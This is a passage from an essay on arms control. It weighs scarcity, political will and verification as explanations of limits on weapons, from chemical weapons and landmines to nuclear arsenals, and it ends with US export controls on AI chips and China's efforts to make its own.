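Syria is the worst failure. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American attack, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Chlorine has so many civilian uses that no government could have kept Syria from having it. The United States bombed Syrian bases in response, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until December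 2024. The ban did not stop a ruler who was fighting for survival and had a powerful ally. Few other governments have used chemical weapons since 1997, although many could make them.

### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. In recent years, armed groups in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen have made their own, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign to ban these mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty.

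In the winter of 2025–26, countries withdrew from the treaty for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December, Finland in January and Poland in February. Lebanon joined, leaving 162 members. The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* reports that Poland destroyed its last stocks only in 2016. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to make a million from 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

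All five countries fear Russia, and the war in Ukraine also changed their view of what mines can do. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that mines had significantly delayed the Russian invasion in 2022. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes her as saying, "It just turned out that these mines were needed." Ukraine cannot legally leave the treaty during a war, so it declared the treaty suspended. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine makes and uses mines, some of them 3D-printed.

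The cost model shows why restraint on an easily made weapon can end quickly. Suppose a mine has a material cost M of 1 and a political cost P of 3. A government that expects a benefit B of 3 abstains, because the total cost is 4. If a war next door raises B to 6, the government arms itself. If the mine were as hard to make as the hardest weapon in the earlier example, with an M of 6, the total cost would be 9 and the government would still abstain, so scarcity can keep a weapon rare even after governments change their minds about it.

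The withdrawals show that a government can lose the will to forgo mines when a threat appears, but this does not always happen. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

### Blinding lasers

A laser strong enough to damage an eye is cheap, and many armies already use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. In 1995 the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one. That year, states agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and the Pentagon cancelled its project. Lamberth and Scharre judge that the ban has succeeded so far. They note that it restricts lasers by intended use rather than by technical features such as power, so armies could keep their other lasers. They also think it is easier to ban a weapon before armed forces have come to rely on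 it.

The ban on blinding lasers is weak evidence of political will because governments gave up very little. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, and a soldier who can aim one can usually fire a rifle instead.

### Hypersonic vehicles and stealth aircraft

Hypersonic vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, which makes them hard to intercept. Air friction heats their surfaces to well over 1,000°C. Russia put its first hypersonic glider into service in 2019 and China displayed one the same year, but the United States, with a far larger military budget, was still struggling to field its own in 2025. No treaty limits these weapons as a class. New START limited Russia's glider because it rides on an intercontinental missile, but that treaty has ended. Exporters also restrict sales of some missiles through an informal arrangement, the Missile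 Technology Control Regime.

Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that send little radar energy back to the receiver. The United States has had them in service since 1983. China and Russia followed more than thirty years later, and no other country has a stealth combat aircraft of its own design in service. No agreement limits stealth aircraft as such. American law forbids exports of the F-22 fighter, and the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences. But it sells the F-35 to many allies, so its restrictions serve more to select buyers than to keep stealth aircraft rare.

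A bottleneck explains well why so few countries make stealth aircraft or hypersonic vehicles. But it has not led those countries to limit themselves, and it may have discouraged them from doing so, since a government with a lead has something to lose by negotiating. Hypersonic vehicles are perhaps too new to judge, since the first cap on American and Soviet missiles came 27 years after the first nuclear test. Stealth aircraft, however, have been in service for more than 40 years.

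### Battleships after 1922

Only a few countries had the shipyards, heavy guns and armour plate to build a modern battleship in 1922, when the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty capped each fleet's total tonnage, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and, with a few exceptions, stopped their construction for ten years. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, some still under construction, and the treaty kept most of his plan.

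Governments wanted to save money after the First World War, and Japan's civilian leaders doubted that they could win a building race against the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented being held to 60% of American or British strength under the Washington Naval Treaty. They gained influence after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

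The treaty ended because the government in Tokyo changed its aims, not because battleships had become easier to build in those 15 years. The bottleneck still mattered, because so few countries built modern battleships that five signatures covered almost all of them. Most admirals in 1922 still thought battleships decided wars at sea, so the signatories were giving up something they considered useful, although aircraft later made it obsolete.

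### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making and holding biological weapons, and nearly every state has joined. Microbes reproduce and many occur in nature, so officials have often assumed that a small group with an ordinary laboratory could make such a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biological weapons, disagrees in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that tacit knowledge is a hidden bottleneck, especially the skill a team builds by working together and loses when its members scatter.

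Her main case is the Soviet Union, which signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In her account, the results were modest for the effort. Scientists at one site had great trouble reproducing another site's work, even with its documents and visits from its staff, and secrecy prevented people from talking when they needed to. Aum Shinrikyo, which also had money and trained scientists, released biological agents several times in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have died from them. The cult did kill people with sarin, which suggests that biological weapons are harder to make than chemical ones.

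Neither case proves that the bottleneck would hold. The Soviet programme wasted much effort but did produce weapons, and an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Aum was a chaotic organisation under an erratic leader, so its failure may reflect poor management as much as missing skill. Some laboratory skills also become automated over time, as Dennis's example of copying DNA shows. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 fit Ouagrham-Gormley's argument better. The FBI attributed them to a scientist who had worked on anthrax for years at an army laboratory, though he died before he could be tried.

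The United States had a working biological arsenal when President Nixon renounced it in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, so a lack of skill cannot explain why it stopped. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and that a ban would help keep a cheap weapon from poorer states. Biological weapons therefore seem hard for a cult to make but feasible for a superpower. It is still unclear how hard they are for the many states in between.

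### American and Soviet arsenals

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear forces, both had everything they needed to expand them. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on the decay of nuclear arms control, puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 each today. Estimates of more than 5,000 each include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

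The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 because it had enough. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of its own highly enriched uranium, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Russia would not have had this surplus to sell if scarcity had been holding it back.

Arms control agreements account for only part of the cuts in American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles. The first, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, but each missile could carry several warheads, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled afterwards. The American stockpile shrank by about a quarter between 1967 and 1987, although no treaty required it. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. In 1991 the two countries signed START, which reduced their long-range forces, and Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands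 of shorter-range weapons through matching announcements.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments said they were still keeping to the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer.

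Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which has more than 600 warheads and is building more. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China says the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts first. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang) reports no concrete agreement. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association as saying the meeting could at best begin a process.

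The United States and Russia could both have built more warheads throughout the life of New START, so a change in their material means cannot explain either the treaty or its end. Perkovich blames its end on domestic politics that punish compromise, new weapons, and a contest among several powers, which is harder to balance than one between two. He adds that American presidents have usually had to fund other weapons to win support for a treaty, which makes restraint expensive at home.

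Scarcity did help in one way, because for decades no other country's arsenal came near those of the two superpowers, and they could make a bargain without involving anyone else. China's growth has made this less true.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre explain such differences by how much states want to control a weapon and whether they could do so. How much they want control depends on the weapon's perceived military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a political or military balance. Control is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few countries need to agree.

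An accident in August 1940 shows why the ability to obey a restriction matters. Germany and Britain had avoided bombing each other's cities until German crews strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre think the fear of such retaliation restrains states far more than a treaty's legal status does. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

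The list of factors doesn't include how hard a weapon is to make, but this affects how many countries must agree to restrict it. Battleships fit this pattern, since agreement among five countries was enough to limit them. Few countries make hypersonic vehicles either, but these weapons remain unrestricted because those countries value them too highly. The scheme is weak because perceived value and horribleness are hard to measure in advance. An analyst who infers them from whether a weapon was restricted is reasoning in a circle, which is also the flaw in many claims about political will.

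States also make many agreements with no means of checking compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by form of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40%, had none. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The count comes from a two-day research event and weights minor agreements the same as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also does not show whether agreements without oversight failed more often. Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice. Governments may also see little need to check on a weapon they expect nobody to want.

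### The low-utility objection

Perhaps governments ban only the weapons they can do without. Nuclear weapons cause far worse suffering than chemical ones, yet nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control is "most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable". If so, the bans on easily made weapons are much weaker evidence of political will.

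In the cost model, a state that abstains from a weapon sacrifices B − M, the weapon's worth minus its cost. If a blinding laser is worth 1 and costs 1, the state sacrifices nothing. If a mine is worth 3 and costs 1, the sacrifice is 2, which is small. The objection therefore has to be weighed separately for each weapon.

The objection that states give up only weapons of little military value is most convincing for blinding lasers. For chemical weapons it is about half right. Gas caused only around 1% of soldiers' deaths in the First World War, and troops with masks and protective suits can fight through it. But it served Iraq well against poorly protected Iranian infantry, so a state with ill-equipped enemies does give something up. Mines were worth even more to countries with long land borders. Finland had built its defence partly around them and for that reason stayed out of the mine ban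 treaty until 2012. Joining was a real sacrifice, and Finland has since withdrawn. The objection fails for battleships in 1922 and for the American and Soviet arsenals as a whole, although the two governments may have thought the particular warheads they scrapped had little value.

A ban can also lower a weapon's value. An army that never trains with gas will not discover new uses for it, and a general who risks prosecution for using it has less reason to want it. But this doesn't fully explain gas's low value, because many generals were already disappointed with it by 1918, before any effective ban existed.

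Even where the objection is correct, it does not support the bottleneck explanation. Governments leave useless weapons alone because B is low, however easy the weapons are to make, whereas a bottleneck raises M. The objection does make the bans on gas, mines and lasers weaker evidence about weapons that governments value highly. The nuclear programmes that states gave up, often under American pressure, are better evidence about those weapons.

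## Verification as a third explanation

Two governments can both want to limit a weapon and still fail to agree because neither can safely check what the other is doing. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, may therefore be a third explanation of arms control success. On this explanation, arms control should succeed where governments can verify compliance at acceptable expense and risk.

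In the cost model, a state that built a weapon always paid the political cost P. Real governments can punish only what they notice. If d is the chance that they notice, a state acquires the weapon when

B > M + d × P

If detection is certain, four of the ten states build the weapon that is fairly easy to make but politically costly (M = 2, P = 4). If the probability of detection, d, falls to one half, the expected cost falls to 4 and six states build it, although other governments are as ready to punish them as before.

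### Transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine why states rarely agree to limit arms, even though both sides would benefit from a deal that preserved their relative strength for less money than an arms race. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can show that it is not arming by giving the other side enough access to its territory. They therefore ask why states refuse that access.

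They build a model with two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period the first state can try to build a weapon at a cost k, and it succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability d. Under a deal, the monitor rewards the state for abstaining and stops if it discovers cheating. The largest reward it can afford is S, the amount the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than under punishment. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

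(q + d(1 − q)) × S ≥ q × G − k

The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Its cheating is discovered either when the weapon appears or when the monitor detects the work. Suppose S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitor must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must detect about 88%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Where spies and satellites can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspections.

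Where they cannot, the first state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defences are weak. Beyond some level of openness, called the security requirement, the monitoring state would do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. If that level is 60% in the example, any monitoring between a third and 60% will support a deal on the slower weapon, but no level will support one on the faster weapon, even though both states would gain from it.

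In the model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. Agreement therefore fails because verifying compliance conflicts with protecting other secrets. This conflict is worse for weapons that a state can make quickly, in small buildings or alongside other secrets. For example, a ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning the material into bombs could require searches of many military bases.

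### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed his security arrangements to the United States, which was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and whose CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

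The case supports the argument, but it also shows how much the danger of inspections depends on politics. If the United States had given up trying to overthrow Saddam, the same inspections would have threatened him less. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting them or measuring their guns. It was too confident about the guns, since Japan later hid the true size of the *Yamato*'s guns for years, but no navy could hide a whole fleet. Aircraft factories, by contrast, could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and conscription gave armies large reserves of trained men. Allied inspectors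 had managed to check limits on armies and air forces in defeated Germany. Britain refused similar inspections at home because its military stocks were dangerously low, and it feared that if France found out, France would stop trusting Britain's promise of help against Germany.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer test, because the same two rivals failed to agree and then succeeded. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated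 the risks, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

### Two properties of a technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain how severe this conflict is. Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert between civilian and military versions. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the same access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

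Their data set covers 24 technologies. Because five of them changed character over time, it contains 29 episodes.

| Zone | Military use easy to distinguish | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | Low | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early spacecraft |
| Detection constraint | No | Mostly low | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
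| Disclosure constraint | Yes | High in at least one sphere | 16 | Agreements on all, including aircraft, artillery and ships, though victors imposed three of them |
| Dead zone | No | Mostly high | 5 | A biological weapons ban without inspections; none on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later spacecraft |

The form of the agreements fits the theory well. Many states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military danger. Governments relied on their own intelligence to verify agreements on ships and machine guns. Egypt and Israel allowed inspections of conventional forces, but only in agreed areas.

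Spacecraft show how a technology can enter the dead zone. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on space. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In one round, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

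Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, but some of their ratings are generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support, although governments had little reason to ban them, but treat hypersonic vehicles as neutral partly because governments saw little benefit in limits. They also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, rating the military and civilian uses of both as hard to distinguish and both as integrated only in the civilian economy, yet place them in different zones. The scores therefore can't explain why the chemical ban has inspectors and the biological ban has none.

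The data set excludes anything that cannot be a weapon or carry one, including components such as microprocessors, so it does not test the theory on AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix scores semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. It leaves them out because states have had little reason to seek mutual limits on them, so counting the absence of such limits as evidence would overstate the support for the theory. The article still extends the theory to military AI, an untested case, predicting that agreements will fail because the technology is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and it suggests limiting behaviour instead of capabilities.

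### Missiles that looked like space rockets

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. Checking it would have been hard because both superpowers launched spacecraft on modified missiles. Sputnik went up on a Soviet R-7, and American astronauts flew on the Atlas. A US intelligence estimate of 1962 had found that the Soviet space and military programmes used the same rockets and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted both countries to declare their factories for missiles and space rockets, announce every launch and let inspectors see each rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union rejected inspections. American officials also had doubts in private, because inspections of factories that made warhead parts might reveal American designs.

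By the end of the decade the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Armies moved missiles into hardened underground silos and increasingly used solid fuel, which let them launch at short notice. Space rockets grew larger, still used liquid fuel and stood for days on well-known launch pads. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could readily tell the two programmes apart. The first agreement capping missile launchers followed in 1972 and required no inspections.

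Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets became easier to distinguish regardless of improvements in surveillance. The two changes probably worked together, since satellites can only detect differences visible from above. A political explanation also fits the dates. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1972 it had caught up. Verification became easier before the superpowers agreed, but this case cannot establish that easier verification alone led to the agreement.

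### Scarce or merely visible

Physical properties can therefore help arms control even when nothing about the weapon is scarce. Dozens of countries can make conventional artillery, for example, but a gun is hard to pass off as civilian equipment. Fissile material has been both hard to make and hard to hide for most of its history, so some of the success analysts attribute to scarcity may be due to visibility.

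The difference matters for the future of nuclear control. Small centrifuge plants would weaken verification even if few states could build them. If many states could enrich uranium, but only in huge plants, inspectors and satellites might still give diplomats enough time to act.

Visibility does nothing by itself, though, because the formula multiplies d by P. Even certain detection adds nothing when nobody is willing to punish the violator, as with Pakistan in the 1980s. A 2010 Carnegie Endowment response to critics of nuclear disarmament proposals argued that verification matters less than enforcement and relations between states, because someone must still stop a violator after detecting the violation. Years of inspections also did not keep New START alive.

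### Three inspections or seven

Supporters of the political explanation go further and argue that governments decide how much verification is enough. Their best example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air, but analysts could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake using seismographs. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

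According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", but later returned to two or three. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev apparently believed that American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted that this would be enough. In a letter reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven. In April, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, the Western powers suggested pooling about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

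Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer on 15 July, as the State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on monitoring AI training, that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections were needed, and the number the United States demanded had fallen by almost two thirds in under three years. Better seismology explains part of that fall, but the offer to pool inspections looks more like bargaining than measurement.

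Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the final treaty well, since the treaty covered the tests that outsiders could detect and omitted those that required inspectors. The theory is less good at explaining why the two sides failed to agree on a number of inspections. The difference between three and seven was small compared with the secrets that even three might have exposed. Khrushchev also withdrew his offer to allow any inspections, which suggests that a compromise on the number would not have saved the wider ban.

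### "Adequate" verification

Nancy Gallagher, whose dissertation was *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), treats "adequate" verification as a political judgement. In Daley's account of her work, technical evidence constrains the argument, because instruments have known limits and false alarms occur at measurable rates. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some use that risk to defeat agreements they already dislike. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents and supporters of a test ban both relied on real science, but opponents assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and escaping notice.

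The standard that American negotiators later adopted leaves the same room for judgement. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate the 1987 missile treaty, as requiring that the United States be able to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Seismologists' estimates of the smallest explosion they would notice can't settle whether a smaller one would be militarily significant.

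Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels over verification are bitter mainly because the underlying conflict is severe. If inspections threatened no secrets, they argue, governments could accept enough of them to satisfy even their own hardliners. That is too optimistic, because some hardliners oppose any agreement and can always demand more. But it is a fair reply to the claim that verification is only a pretext, since nobody could have argued about the number of inspections if seismographs had identified every underground test.

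### Doubt about an adversary

Vaynman (2026) has since given domestic politics a larger role. In *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, she argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes agreements more likely. A new leader or public unrest makes other governments less sure of their old assumptions about that state, even if they can't tell whether it has changed for the better.

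Suppose a state gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 15 without inspections but only 3 with them. Inspections also expose secrets worth 2, whether or not the rival cheats. If the state thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat, it expects to lose from any deal. At 50%, it expects to gain 1.5 from a deal with inspections and lose 2.5 from one without them. Vaynman calls this the risking pathway, in which enemies accept intrusive monitoring because cooperation has become worth the risk. At 10%, the state does better without inspections and may rely on an informal understanding. If its doubts then grow a little, it may want a written agreement with light monitoring, such as exchanges of information, which Vaynman calls hedging.

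Vaynman's opening example is again the missile treaty of 1987. In September of that year, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Officials in Moscow had been studying the losses of Reagan's party in the 1986 elections and his troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the treaty, though she acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

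Political upheaval is much more common than arms control, so it can't predict when a particular agreement will come. The 1987 treaty also followed a redesign of the inspections. Doubt about the other side may have persuaded each government to risk a deal, but American officials had already found the earlier inspection plan too dangerous for their own factories, and without a safer plan they would still have had little to sign.

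## AI chips: how hard they are to make and to withhold

A government can refuse to sell an input without the other side's consent and without inspectors in the other side's territory. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI this way by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines and parts used to make them. This is the largest attempt so far to withhold a material input to AI.

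### Who can make an AI chip

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths of light make finer patterns, so more switches fit on the chip. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, which "immersion" models focus more sharply through a thin layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and need fewer steps for difficult patterns. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018, but after American pressure it let the licence expire in 2019 before the machine shipped.

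Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. ASML sold its first ones more than twenty years ago. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the electronics company Huawei finances and coordinates the Chinese effort, and that SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, is testing the main machine. The machine reportedly contains lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If it does contain them, China still depends on a foreign part even for this older type of machine.

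Chinese EUV is further off. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October that China is developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A Chinese start-up has shown a light source of about 15 watts, which it expects to commercialise in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the 11 watts of a source in ASML's early machines in 2012. Chips made with EUV went on sale seven years later, in 2019, so at ASML's pace China would need about seven years to reach the same point. A follower may go faster because it knows the method works, as Kemp found with centrifuges. But the start-up seems to have measured its power before the mirrors absorb some of the light, and a light source is only one part of the machine.

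Without EUV, SMIC prints fine patterns by splitting each one into several DUV exposures, and every exposure adds a chance of error. If a chip has 20 fine layers and each exposure ruins 1% of chips, 82% survive with one exposure per layer, but only 45% survive with four. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to an analysis that Kwang and Lee cite.

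Memory seems to be the tightest constraint at present. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to the processor so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Three companies dominate the supply: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, with 50% and 33% of revenue, and Micron of the United States, with 18%. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT is the closest, and The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* describes its plans. Only 20–30% of CXMT's advanced HBM chips work, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

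Design is the easiest step for China. Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon and others have their own AI chips. Huawei concedes that its Ascend chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's and plans to compensate by linking up to 100,000 of them in a cluster, as The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports. Memory shortages limit how much this helps, since each extra chip needs memory too.

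Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei claimed to have more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "super-nodes" in use. At the standard size of 384 chips each, that is about 384,000 chips over several years. This total is a poor guide to how many SMIC can make, because many of the chips may contain processors made elsewhere. Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in 2025 that, according to government officials, Huawei had used front companies to get more than two million Ascend processors from TSMC in Taiwan. Each 910C uses two, so that stock alone would be enough for a million chips.

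Huawei says its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but nobody has verified this. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei plans no large exports because it cannot meet demand at home. According to Inc. Russia, the company has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

### Controls since October 2022

American officials have repeatedly changed which chips they restrict, partly because Nvidia designed new ones to fit each rule.

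| Date | US measure | What Chinese firms could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are both very fast and able to exchange data with each other quickly; limits on chipmaking tools | The A800 and H800, equally fast chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits on processing speed whatever the links | The H20, a much slower chip with fast memory |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM | Memory from stockpiles and unofficial sellers |
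| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Weaker chips; rented chips abroad |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | The H20, if Beijing agreed |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | The H200, if Beijing agreed |
| November 2026 | Licence required for foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms on a large scale | Smaller rented clusters |

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and had been off limits to China. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping and after months of lobbying by Nvidia. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship China no more than half the number it sold to American customers for domestic use, and each chip had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese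 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed banned.

In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of Nvidia's H200 chips, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. Nvidia's sales of these and related chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

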